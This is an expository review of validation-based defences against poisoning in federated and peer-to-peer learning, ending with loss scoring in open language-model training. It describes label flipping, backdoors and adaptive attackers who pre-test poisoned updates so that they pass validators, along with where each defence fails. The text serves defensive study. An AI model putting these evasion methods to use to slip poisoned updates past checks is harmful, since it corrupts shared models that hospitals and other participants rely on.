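The corrupted validation data help explain this. Suppose five of the ten nodes flip their labels and each node has 25 validation images per class. Then 125 of the 250 airplanes are labelled "bird". Suppose also that an honest model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the images in every class and never mistakes an airplane for a bird, and that a corrupted model differs only in predicting "bird" whenever the honest model predicts "airplane".

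The honest model matches the labels of 100 of the 125 correctly labeled airplanes, and the corrupted model matches the labels of 100 of the 125 mislabeled ones. They do equally well on everything else, so their micro-accuracies are identical.

| Score | Honest model | Corrupted model | Total weight of the five corrupted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-accuracy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Macro-accuracy | 0.77 | 0.72 | 48% |
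| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.41 | 35% |

With six corrupted nodes, micro-accuracy would favour the corrupted models. The geometric mean still penalises them because they misclassify every image labelled "airplane". But if a corrupted model got just five of the 125 right, its geometric mean would rise from 0.41 to 0.59. Stripelis and colleagues saw some corrupted nodes receive higher weights because their models classified a few airplanes correctly by chance.

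With six corrupted nodes, training with the geometric mean took about 200 rounds to reach the overall accuracy that the honest nodes alone reached in about 100. But the shared model recognised only 30 per cent of airplanes, compared with 50 per cent when five nodes were corrupt. This has only a small effect on overall accuracy, because airplanes are a tenth of the test images. With micro- or macro-accuracy instead of the geometric mean, the shared model did not learn to recognise airplanes reliably once half the nodes were corrupt.

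When the three largest nodes flipped some of their labels, the geometric mean gave a better shared model than excluding those nodes. They held 35,815 of the 50,000 images, and about nine in ten of their labels were correct, so excluding them would have discarded most of the good data. Reducing a source's weight instead of excluding it keeps its correct data in training.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from detecting corruption. Ordinary averaging did worse than all three scores in this setting even when no node was corrupt, and micro-accuracy beat it despite giving corrupted and honest nodes equal weight. The scores don't depend on how many images a node has. That alone may have helped, because ordinary averaging gives the largest node 38 times the weight of the smallest.

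#### Where it fails

Stripelis and colleagues tested the method only on nodes with the same mix of classes. If a hospital has never treated a certain disease, its model may misclassify every example of that disease, and the geometric mean would penalise it as heavily as an attacker's model. The method also assumes that every node reports its results truthfully.

Performance weighting gives a source a low score but does not classify it as corrupt. The study set no threshold for flagging a source, so it reports no false-alarm or miss rates. It also sent every local model to every other node without protection, though it suggested adding noise or rounding the parameters as possible remedies.

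### Testing averages of several updates

Zhao and colleagues' earlier method needs fewer transfers and reveals less about each node. In a typical round, the server selects 50 of 100 nodes and averages their updates in groups of five to form ten sub-models. It sends each one to three validators that did not contribute to it.

A validator compares the sub-model's accuracy on each class with the current shared model's. It returns one yes-or-no answer per class, where "no" means the sub-model does much worse. Zhao and colleagues chose this format because a malicious validator could exaggerate a numerical score without limit.

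The server counts how many validators report a problem and multiplies the sub-model's contribution by a coefficient:

c = max(v − 4v(r − 1)²/(e − 2)², 0)

Here e is the number of validators, r is the number that report a problem, and v is the coefficient after one report, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.5. With ten validators, one to five reports give coefficients of 0.50, 0.47, 0.38, 0.22 and 0. With three validators, one report halves the sub-model's contribution and a second removes it. The formula makes sense only when there is at least one report, since with three validators and no reports it would also give zero. A sub-model without reports presumably keeps its full weight.

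#### Why small groups expose scaled updates

In the earlier example with ten hospitals, the attacker returned a value of 12 to move the average from 2 to 3. In a group of five, the same value moves the average to (4 × 2 + 12)/5 = 4, past the target of 3. In a real model, overshooting the target for many parameters damages accuracy on ordinary examples, which validators can notice.

The attacker can adapt by returning 7, which makes the group's average 3. But the server then averages this group with the other five hospitals, which brings the final value down to 2.5. In the experiments, the attack's scaling had to match the size of the group for the attack to work within a sub-model without harming ordinary accuracy.

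#### When nodes hold different classes

A hospital without pneumonia patients cannot test whether a model recognises pneumonia. Each node therefore first reports to the server which classes it has enough examples of, such as more than 100 pictures of cars. The server then finds e validators per class for every sub-model. A node with several classes can test them all after receiving the sub-model once, so in one example four nodes are enough to give every class two validators.

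The server limits the number of sub-models, and so the number of groups, to the number of nodes that hold the rarest class. With 50 updates and only five hospitals that have enough X-rays of a rare disease, it makes five groups of ten instead of ten groups of five. A poisoned update then has less effect on its group's score, and a bad score leaves ten hospitals to investigate instead of five.

#### Results

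The attacks included relabelling the digit 1 as 5 and a backdoor like the earlier one with green cars. Zhao and colleagues mainly reported how much an alarm weakened an attack. When one of ten sub-models had been successfully attacked, a coefficient of 0.75 did not stop the attack. One report gave a coefficient of 0.5, which reduced the attack's success rate to about 15 per cent, and two reports reduced the rate to 10 per cent.

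These figures describe what happens after a validator raises an alarm, not how often validators raise one. For a network with 10 malicious nodes among 100, the study also calculated a probability of 0.0003 that a poisoned sub-model would go only to malicious validators. This probability doesn't measure how often poisoning is missed, because an honest validator can also fail to notice it.

### Scoring a model by its worst class

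*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) also gives validators mixtures of local models, partly to stop them reconstructing another node's training images. One version groups similar updates and averages each group. The other makes a separate mixture for each node, giving 25 per cent of the weight to that node's update and 75 per cent to similar updates from others. This second version lets the server judge each node separately without showing that node's model to anyone else.

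For each class, a validator measures how much the mixture lowers the loss:

impact on class c = average loss of the last shared model on c − average loss of the mixture on c

A positive value is good, as with Zeno's score. The server averages each class's result over the validators and uses the lowest class average as the mixture's score. It keeps the better-scoring half of the mixtures, limits the size of the original updates that went into them, and averages those updates.

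Suppose a poisoned mixture lowers the loss by 0.03 on nine classes and raises it by 0.20 on the tenth. Its mean impact, the average reduction in loss, is 0.007. An honest mixture that lowers the loss by 0.005 on every class has a lower mean but a much higher minimum, 0.005 compared with −0.20. In a test on CIFAR-10, using the minimum instead of the mean raised the final model's accuracy on the attacked class from 73 to 84 per cent.

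Scoring each class separately also removes one cause of bad columns. A validator with mostly car images and one with mostly bird images would give the same model different overall scores, but they can still agree about its effect on cars. Kabir and colleagues tested this with 100 validators in ten groups, drawing half of each validator's data from its group's main class. The average distance between two validators' reports was almost the same within a group (0.0126) as between groups (0.0128). The method does not directly correct for differences within a class, such as those between children's and adults' X-rays.

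#### Results against other defences

In the main comparison, 40 per cent of nodes relabelled one class as another, such as automobiles as trucks. The table shows the percentage of the attacked class that the final model classified correctly. The strongest competitor by this measure was FLTrust, in which the server trains a model on its own clean data and gives little or no weight to updates that point in a different direction.

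| Data | No defence | FLTrust | FLShield with groups | FLShield with one mixture per node | Perfect removal of malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 36.9 | 59.7 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| EMNIST (digits) | 64.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50.7 | 57.2 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Loan records | 47.6 | 89.1 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |

On CIFAR-10 with no defense in place, the attack reduced accuracy on automobiles by 33 percentage points but overall accuracy by less than 3. A validator that measured only overall accuracy could easily have missed it.

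FLShield rejected every malicious update in this CIFAR-10 test. The version with groups also rejected 9 per cent of honest updates, and the other version rejected 13 per cent. The 13 per cent follows from the rule that the server discards half of the mixtures. It fits a round with 25 updates, ten of them malicious, in which the server keeps 13. Even if the server ranks all the malicious updates last, it must reject 2 of the 15 honest ones, which is 13.3 per cent. With no malicious nodes, it would reject 12 of 25 honest updates, which is the same weakness as SafeFL's median cut-off.

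Kabir and colleagues also tried measuring accuracy in each class instead of loss. The server then accepted 26 per cent of the malicious mixtures, compared with none when it used loss, and the final model classified only 25 per cent of the attacked class correctly.

FLShield failed when validators received the local models unmixed. The study's explanation is that a model trained on one node's data generalises less well, so even honest models can look bad. Performance weighting worked with unmixed models, but its equal-sized nodes had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each, whereas FLShield's had 500.

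### Measuring the gain over the shared model

Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, used cryptography to fill in part of the cross-evaluation table while hiding both the local models and the validation data. The score of node i's model on node j's data is:

gain = accuracy of model i on j's data − accuracy of the last shared model on j's data

Subtracting the shared model's accuracy largely corrects for a bad column. In the example with four hospitals, suppose the last shared model scored 0.89 on B's data and 0.65 on C's mislabelled data. A's model scores 0.91 and 0.67, so its gain is 0.02 on both.

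With 100 nodes, of which at most 10 are malicious, SLVR tests each model on the data of 21 randomly chosen nodes. It drops the five highest and five lowest accuracy gains and averages the other 11. It then combines the 90 models with the best averages into the shared model, excluding any whose updates exceed a size limit. A second version uses prediction confidence instead of accuracy, so it does not require labels.

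Choi and colleagues compared SLVR with simpler checks on the size or direction of an update. Against ordinary attacks such as flipped labels, all the methods reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, between 0.77 and 0.80. Accuracy differed more when the attacker designed the attack against the defence in use. The table gives the shared model's accuracy after 500 rounds, with 10 of 100 nodes malicious.

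| Data | Best competing defence | SLVR with accuracy | SLVR with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.798 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.431 | 0.836 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.291 | 0.733 | 0.735 |

These are large improvements on the two harder datasets, but the comparison did not include FLShield or other methods that test models on nodes' data. Choi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the shared model, but not what fraction of malicious updates SLVR rejected. Like FLShield, SLVR rejects honest models even when there is no attack.

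Validation data held by nodes can reflect changes that a server's fixed dataset would miss. In one experiment, 100 nodes began with handwritten digits, and groups of 20 later switched to photographs of house numbers. Defences with a fixed reference set of handwritten digits rejected the updates from the new data, while SLVR adapted. However, Choi and colleagues turned off SLVR's size limit for this test. A similar limit in a competing method rejected the house-number updates, so SLVR might adapt less well with its limit on.

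### Judging neighbours in a peer-to-peer network

Without a server, nobody sees the whole cross-evaluation table. Each node sees only its own column, the scores of its neighbours' models on its own data. In the example with four hospitals, C would find that A's and D's models score about 0.66. With no other column for comparison, it could not tell that its own labels were at fault. It could still compare each neighbour's model with its own, which also scores 0.66.

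#### Sentinel

Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, in *Sentinel*, based a peer-to-peer defence on this comparison in 2024. A node first discards neighbours' models whose parameters point in a very different direction from its own. It measures the loss of the rest on at least 300 of its own validation examples, averages each neighbour's loss over all rounds so far, and calculates a weight:

weight = exp(−(L_neighbour − L_own)/L_own)

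A neighbour whose model has a lower loss than the node's own gets a weight of 1, and any weight below a chosen threshold becomes zero. The node then adjusts the remaining models for size and averages them using these weights.

Suppose the node's own loss is 0.50 and a neighbour's is 0.60. The weight is exp(−0.2), or 0.82. If the losses later fall to 0.10 and 0.20, the gap is still 0.10, but the weight is now exp(−1), or 0.37. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the node's own model improves.

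The tests used ten nodes, all connected to one another, with 10, 50 or 80 per cent of them malicious. When all nodes had similar data and the attackers added noise to their models, Sentinel's F1 score was at most 0.04 lower than that of plain averaging without an attack. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.) Sentinel was the only defence tested that withstood random label changes by 80 per cent of the nodes.

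When nodes held different data, Sentinel reduced performance even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, its F1 score was 0.45, compared with 0.60 for plain averaging. Feng and colleagues attributed such drops to excessive filtering and noted that the loss test can penalise nodes whose data contain genuine minority patterns.

#### RankGuard

*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a search engine without a central operator. Each user's device trains a model on the user's clicks to rank search results, then sends it to a few randomly chosen devices (seven in a network of 100). When 20 devices sent poisoned models and the recipients didn't check them, ranking accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

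Their defence, RankGuard, tests an incoming model on the user's past searches. For each search, it calculates how much better the incoming model explains the clicks than the node's own model, after correcting for people's habit of clicking the top results. It then combines these differences into a t-statistic, which measures how large the average difference is relative to its uncertainty:

t = √n · (mean difference)/(standard deviation of the differences)

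Here n is the number of past searches. The incoming model gets a share of 1/(1 + exp(−κt)) in the new average, where κ controls how sharply the share changes with t, and the node's own model gets the rest.

Suppose κ = 1 and the incoming model is better by a mean of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A history of 100 searches then gives t = 2, and the incoming model's share is 0.88. If it is worse by the same amount, its share is 0.12. With only 25 searches, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, because there is less evidence. An incoming model that does exactly as well as the node's own gets a share of 0.5.

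The node also trained on its click history, so those clicks are not strictly held-out data. This gives the node's own model an advantage, which probably makes the test more conservative. Gregoriadis and colleagues found that RankGuard outperformed the other defences in most settings across four datasets and four attacks, and was up to 62 times more computationally efficient than its closest competitors.

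#### Learned Neighbor Trust

In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a node sends validation images without their labels to its neighbours, which return predictions. Nodes never exchange models, so neighbours can use different kinds of model, but the images leave the node. Hospitals may not be allowed to share X-rays this way.

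The node calculates each neighbour's accuracy on every class. It also estimates which classes the neighbour mostly predicts and how well those classes match the node's own data. A small neural network turns this information into trust weights that add up to 1. The node uses the weights to combine its neighbours' predictions with its own, and to decide how much to learn from those predictions during training.

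On CIFAR-10, with 50 nodes and about four neighbours each, this gave an accuracy of 0.865, compared with 0.795 for the best competing method. A simpler rule that set the weights from validation accuracy on each class reached 0.849, so the validation scores account for most of the improvement. The nodes were all honest but had different data and models. Lanier and colleagues left attacks to future work, so a low trust weight means that a neighbour isn't useful to a particular node, which is weak evidence that its data are corrupt.

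### What the tests cost

The table compares the work in one round of testing. An evaluation is one run of one model on one node's validation data. The counts leave out evaluations of a node's own model or the current shared model, and transfers that ordinary training already requires.

| Method | Setting | Extra model transfers | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weighting | 10 nodes | 90 | 90 |
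| Zhao and colleagues | 50 updates in 10 groups, 3 validators each | 30 | 30 |
| FLShield, one mixture per node | 25 updates, 15 validators each | 375 | 375 |
| SLVR | 100 nodes, at most 10 malicious | none to other nodes | 2,100 |
| Sentinel | 10 nodes, all connected | none | up to 90 |
| RankGuard | 100 nodes, 7 recipients each | none | 700 |
| Learned Neighbor Trust | 50 nodes, about 4 neighbours each | none | about 200 |

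Peer-to-peer methods need no extra transfers because nodes already exchange models or predictions with their neighbours. For the other methods, the extra traffic is the number of transfers multiplied by the size of the model. The 30 transfers per round in the method from Zhao and colleagues total 110 megabytes with a 3.67-megabyte model, and would total 300 gigabytes with a 10-gigabyte model.

SLVR avoids sending models to other nodes, but evaluating them under encryption is slow. Choi and colleagues timed the accuracy check for 20 nodes on a simulated long-distance network, and one round took 58 minutes. They used a model with 11 million parameters and ten validation examples per node.

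## Tracking the shared model's validation score at every node

SLVR needs slow cryptography because it measures individual local models without revealing them. Measuring only the shared model is simpler. Every node receives the shared model anyway, so each can score it on its own held-out data, and the server can use secure aggregation throughout. If the scores change unusually from one round to the next, something in the latest round may have been corrupt.

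The drawback is that an alarm identifies a bad round but not the source responsible.

### BaFFLe

Andreina and colleagues designed BaFFLe to detect backdoors in this way. It adds a vote to each round of federated learning:

1. The server combines the contributors' updates into a new shared model.
2. It sends the new model to ten randomly chosen validators, along with a history of recently accepted models.
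3. Each validator compares the new model with the history on its own data and votes to accept or reject it.
4. If enough validators vote to reject (five of the ten by default), the server discards the new model and starts the next round from the previous one.

#### Comparing errors class by class

A validator looks at errors in each class instead of overall accuracy. For every class y, it calculates two error rates:

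- the share of its validation examples that belong to y and that the model misclassifies;
- the share that the model wrongly assigns to y.

It then subtracts the new model's error rates from the previous model's. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per round.

Suppose a validator has 500 photographs. The previous model misclassified 8 cars, and the new one misclassifies 20. The change for cars is 8/500 − 20/500 = −0.024. If the new model also makes 12 fewer errors on other classes, its overall accuracy stays the same, but the change for cars still stands out.

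#### The local outlier factor

The validator treats the 20 numbers as the coordinates of a point. A history of 21 accepted models contains 20 changes from one model to the next, so the validator has 20 earlier points for comparison.

The local outlier factor measures how isolated the new point is by comparing its distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. If the earlier points lie 0.01 from their neighbours and the new point lies 0.03 from its neighbours, the factor is roughly 3. A factor near 1 means the new point is no more isolated than its neighbours.

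The validator also sets the cut-off from the history. It calculates the factor for recently accepted models and averages the latest ones (five, if the history contains 20 changes). If the new model's factor is above this average, the validator votes to reject it. The cut-off is therefore higher after erratic honest rounds than after steady ones.

An average is a low cut-off that some honest models will exceed by chance, but the vote compensates for this. If each of ten validators rejected an honest model 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five or more would reject it in only about 3 per cent of rounds. In practice their errors are not fully independent, since all ten test the same model.

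#### False alarms and misses

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, with 100 nodes and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 3,550. Ten nodes contributed to each round. The nodes had different mixes of classes, and the shared model was already more than 90 per cent accurate when the attacks began.

A single malicious node scaled up its update to replace the shared model with a poisoned version. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. No validator had backdoor images, so validators could detect the attack only through its side effects on ordinary photographs. The FEMNIST attack relabelled a whole class, so a validator with ordinary examples of that class could notice it directly.

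The table compares voting by nodes with a server applying the same test alone on its own data. Each range covers three ways of dividing the data between the server and the nodes.

| Data | Changes in history | False alarms, nodes vote | Misses, nodes vote | False alarms, server alone | Misses, server alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 16.4–19.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 11.4–19.3% | 0% |
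| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 2.1–16.8% | 0–40% |
| FEMNIST | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| FEMNIST | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0–17.9% | 0% |
| FEMNIST | 30 | 0% | 0–10% | 1–22% | 0% |

With 20 changes in the history, voting by nodes caught every attack and raised far fewer false alarms than the server alone. Holding more data did not consistently lower the server's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, which was 11.4 per cent with a tenth of the images, 19.3 per cent with a twentieth and 13.6 per cent with a hundredth. The low cut-off may explain more of these false alarms than a shortage of images does. On FEMNIST, however, the server's rate rose steadily from 0 to 17.9 per cent as its share of the data shrank.

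Detection depended heavily on the length of the history. With a history of 10 changes, the FEMNIST validators accepted every model, poisoned or not, and with 30, voting on CIFAR-10 missed up to 60 per cent of attacks. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 because it gave the best balance in these tests, so the results for 20 are probably somewhat optimistic. An operator with a different task would need to find a suitable length without knowing what attacks to expect.

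The number of attacks was also small. The CIFAR-10 rates for 20 changes are consistent with 140 honest models and 10 attacks in each setting, so a false-alarm rate of 2.9 per cent would mean that four honest models were wrongly flagged. A method that misses one attack in five on average would still have about an 11 per cent chance of catching all ten.

Voting alone does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate. In tests in *PoCQ* (2026), two other schemes in which validators vote on individual updates excluded between a tenth and four-fifths of honest contributions.

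#### Starting early in training

BaFFLe needs a history of mostly honest models, and the shared model changes too quickly at the start of training for that history to be useful. In a separate test, Andreina and colleagues therefore turned BaFFLe on only after 500 rounds and let the attacker poison the model twice before then. On CIFAR-10, the early backdoors disappeared within a round. BaFFLe detected all but one of the later attacks across the two datasets.

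Sending the history also takes a lot of bandwidth. With a 10-megabyte model, 20 past models add about 200 megabytes for each validator. Compression could reduce this to about 20 megabytes, and a validator that has served recently needs only the models it missed. With a 10-gigabyte model, the uncompressed history would be about 200 gigabytes.

#### Attackers who test their updates first

An adaptive attacker can run the same validation function before submitting an update. In this test, the attacker knew the length of the history and the number of votes needed, and submitted only poisoned updates that passed validation on the attacker's own data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that BaFFLe missed on CIFAR-10.

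| Share of data held by nodes | Attack | Nodes vote | Server alone | Nodes and server vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | Adaptive | 11.1 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 95% | Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | Adaptive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | Standard | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | Adaptive | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |

Andreina and colleagues argued that an attacker cannot control how a poisoned model behaves on data the attacker has never seen. Ten validators with different data are harder to fool than one server, and the results suggest this. But the percentages suggest that each entry covers only nine attacks, so 11.1 per cent would be one missed attack and 33.3 per cent would be three. Voting by nodes also missed one standard attack here, although it missed none in the earlier test with the same settings.

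*CrowdGuard* (2022) reports a much worse result for BaFFLe, with the backdoor still working 80 per cent of the time. Its tests used a CIFAR-10 model at an earlier stage of training, with 30 clean rounds to build up the history. The attacker trained the poisoned update both to carry the backdoor and to look normal.

The two results are not directly comparable. *CrowdGuard* proposes a competing defence, and its test began at round 100, when the model may still have been changing too fast for BaFFLe. But the failure is consistent with a more general objection in the same study, that BaFFLe can work only if a backdoor changes predictions on ordinary data, and a skilled attacker tries to prevent such changes.

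### Finding the source after an alarm

Discarding a round also discards the honest updates in it. Suppose 10 of 100 nodes are malicious and the server picks ten contributors at random. About 67 per cent of rounds will include at least one malicious node, and a perfect detector would discard them all. The problem is worse for the ten hospitals because they all contribute to every round, so one persistent attacker could stop training altogether unless the server found another way to identify and exclude it.

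#### Using the lists of participants

When participation varies, the server can compare good and bad rounds with its record of who took part. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, did this with three rules based on how much each round improved the shared model's accuracy:

- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, each contributor gains a point.
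- If a round improves the model less than the next round does, each contributor loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, each contributor loses a point.

Suppose accuracy rises by 3 percentage points in the first round, when A and B contribute, falls by 1 in the second, when A and C contribute, and rises by 4 in the third, when B and D contribute. A and C each lose two points from their scores for the second round, and B and D each gain one for the third. A and C are tied, but later rounds will pair them with other nodes. If C is corrupt, A's score should gradually recover relative to C's.

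Pejó and colleagues tested this with attackers who reversed the sign of their updates. After 100 rounds with five nodes, two of which contributed to each round, the attacker's score was 23 to 27 points below the honest average. With 100 nodes and ten contributors per round, the gap was only 1.4 to 5 points. In the larger setup, each node takes part in about ten rounds, and nine other nodes affect the result each time.

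Like a median cut-off, the rules only rank nodes. They also give no information about the ten hospitals, because nodes that take part in exactly the same rounds always get the same score. Pejó and colleagues regarded the method partly as a privacy leak, because it reveals the quality of a participant's data despite secure aggregation. To prevent this, they suggested having every node take part in every round.

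#### Testing overlapping groups

The server can also create the variation it needs by testing overlapping groups of nodes. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies secure aggregation to each group and tests the group's average. Suppose hospitals A, B and D form one group and B, C and E form another. If both averages score badly, B alone could be responsible, because it is the only hospital in both groups, but A and C could also both be corrupt. If only the first average scores badly, A and D are the suspects. Since more than one combination of corrupt nodes can fit the results, the method estimates which combination best explains all of them.

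In the main experiments, the server put 15 nodes into eight overlapping groups of four and tested the groups once, using 100 validation images. Five malicious nodes had labelled horses in CIFAR-10 as deer. Without a defence, the final model classified 38.4 per cent of horses as deer. One version of the method reduced this to 5.3 per cent, close to the 3.7 per cent achieved by removing exactly the malicious nodes. But the model's overall accuracy was 76.5 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent for perfect removal, probably because the method also excluded honest nodes.

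The server in this test measured accuracy on horses, the class under attack, but in practice its operator would not know in advance which class to watch. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggested monitoring every class instead. The method also gives up some privacy, since each node's update is hidden among four updates instead of fifteen.

### A brain-tumour model trained at 71 sites

Comparing scores with their recent history can reveal only sudden changes, so it may miss a hospital that has mislabelled its scans since the first round. Comparing the nodes' scores with one another can help in such cases.

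In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Each site held out 20 per cent of its cases, and the project tested the shared model on those cases in every round. The server averaged the sites' updates inside secure hardware, which kept the individual updates confidential.

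The labels were outlines of three regions of the tumour. Specialists at each site were supposed to correct outlines that a program had drawn. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the model's outline matches the specialist's:

Dice = 2 × (volume in both outlines) / (volume in the model's outline + volume in the specialist's outline)

If the specialist marks 100 cubic millimetres, the model marks 80, and the two regions overlap by 60, the score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67. Identical outlines score 1.

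Some sites had labelled their scans incorrectly. When the errors were serious enough to affect the score across all sites, the researchers noticed during training and had them corrected. They found subtler errors only after training, by looking for sites where the shared model scored unusually badly.

#### Site 48

Site 48 was one of these. Its scores were unstable and well below the average for all sites. For each of the three tumour regions, Pati and colleagues compared the site's average score with the overall average round by round, and reported p-values below 3 × 10⁻¹².

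Site 48 had 46 patients, so its held-out set contained only about nine, and the model was scored on those same patients in every round. These tiny p-values therefore show that the gap persisted throughout training, but they are much weaker evidence about how the model would perform on other patients from the site.

The low scores also do not show that Site 48 harmed the model. The site supplied less than 1 per cent of the patients, so without it the shared model would probably have been almost the same and scored about as badly on the site's scans. The site's validation labels may be wrong, like those of hospital C in the previous section, so that the model loses points for drawing the correct outline. Unusual patients or scanners could also lower the scores.

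Pati and colleagues suspected that the validation labels were wrong. A small sample of data that Site 48 had shared contained similar errors. The scores had drawn attention to the site, but the evidence for mislabelling came from examining some of its data. If a hospital cannot share even a few scans, someone there has to examine the data.

Conversely, the comparison can miss a site with corrupt training data but correct validation labels. All sites test the same shared model, so that site would get much the same score as the others.

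Accuracy across all sites kept improving during training, which Pati and colleagues took as a sign of robustness to poor data. They acknowledged that they did not know how much better the model would have been without the faulty cases. The errors at Site 48 may have done little damage because the site was small.

The researchers inspected the scores by hand. In retrospect, they recommended automatically alerting a site when its score is unusually low, so that its staff can look at the cases the model gets wrong. They suggested generating these alerts on the site's own computers to limit what leaves the site.

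### Comparing each node with the average

An automatic alert needs a rule for what counts as unusually low. Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed one for local models. The server flags node i if

aᵢ < ā − t

where aᵢ is the accuracy of its local model, ā is the average over all nodes and t is a tolerance that shrinks as training proceeds. Their formula allows a gap of about 13 percentage points in the first round and 5 in the sixteenth. If the average is 75 per cent in the last of these rounds, the server flags any model below about 70 per cent. Unlike a median cut-off, this rule can accept every node.

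A second version also applies the same rule to each class, with a tolerance almost five times as large. The test used CIFAR-10 with ten nodes, two of them poisoned, for 16 rounds, which gives 32 poisoned models and 128 honest ones.

| Corruption | Rule | Poisoned models flagged | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on 900 of 2,500 images | Overall accuracy | 16 of 32 | 3 of 128 |
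| One class relabelled as another | Overall accuracy | 14 of 32 | 1 of 128 |
| One class relabelled at random | Overall accuracy | 6 of 32 | 3 of 128 |
| One class relabelled at random | Overall and per class | 22 of 32 | 3 of 128 |
| No training, shared model returned unchanged | Overall and per class | 6 of 32 | 3 of 128 |

False alarms were rare, but the rule usually missed at least a third of the poisoned models. Checking each class separately helped a great deal when the attacker relabelled only one. Relabelling one class as another reduced the shared model's overall accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on one class from 83 to 73 per cent.

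The results may not carry over to other settings, because Valadi and colleagues fitted the tolerance to the variation among their own nodes, which all had equal amounts of similar data. They did not test nodes with dissimilar data and expected the rule to need changes for such nodes.

The researchers also tried disconnecting any node that the server had flagged three times in ten rounds. This removed both of the nodes that weren't training, but the shared model still finished 1.1 percentage points below normal because their training was still missing. The shortfall was about the same when the nodes stayed connected.

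Nodes cannot falsify these accuracies, because the server measures every local model on 10,000 test images that it holds itself. This requires a large test set and access to the individual models. A server without them could ask each node to report its own accuracy, but the rule would then flag only nodes that report a low one, and an attacker could report a figure close to the average. Even a truthful node could pass with mislabelled data, since its validation labels may contain the same errors as its training labels.

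### Losses that nodes report themselves

Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, rely entirely on reports. Each node sends its average training loss with its update, and the server calculates how much that loss has changed since the previous round:

relative change = |current loss − previous loss| / previous loss

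The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The server flags a node if the change is above an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a node if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean the node isn't really training.

A flagged node stays in training with a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the upper threshold is 1, the penalty lasts three rounds and the reduced weight is 0.2. A node that reports losses of 0.50 and then 0.45 has a relative change of 0.1 and keeps its full weight. If it next reports 1.35, the change is 2, which is above the threshold, so its weight falls to 0.2. It regains its full weight after three rounds without another flag. The delay is meant to stop an attacker from regaining influence by behaving well for a single round.

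The test ran for 20 rounds on five nodes, one of them malicious, with different sets of handwritten digits. The shared model's final accuracy was 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 with ordinary averaging.

The attack that Bhaskar and colleagues describe doesn't easily explain this improvement. The malicious node took part in training but altered the loss it reported. Ordinary averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so a false report alone could not have reduced accuracy to 0.41. The node may also have sent harmful updates, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. The study doesn't give false-alarm or miss rates, which would help settle this.

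The rule can detect a false report only if the reported losses look erratic or stuck. A malicious node can avoid this by inventing losses that fall smoothly, whatever its update does to the shared model. A node with mislabelled data may not need to invent its losses, because its training loss can fall as smoothly as an honest node's while its model learns to reproduce the wrong labels.

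## Loss scoring in open language-model training

A validator that measures losses itself does not have to trust the figures nodes report. Gauntlet, introduced in 2025, does this for language models that strangers train together over the internet. Its scores determine whose updates go into the shared model and how much each participant earns.

The training text is public here, so there are no private records to protect. But the validator receives only each participant's finished update, so it cannot see how they used the text. A participant may have trained on the part the system assigned, trained on something else, or copied another participant's work.

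### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes running Gauntlet on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital tokens. Anyone could join without approval. Participants received a training script but could change it, and they could earn more by training on extra text or choosing better settings.

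A validator could check such work by repeating part of it and comparing the results. But a participant who had improved on the script would fail that comparison, so Gauntlet scores the effect of the update instead:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current shared model, Δ is the participant's update, β is the size of the test step and D is a random sample of text. The loss L is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next in the text. If an update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.497, its score is 0.003. The scoring formula is the same as Zeno's, but without the penalty for large updates.

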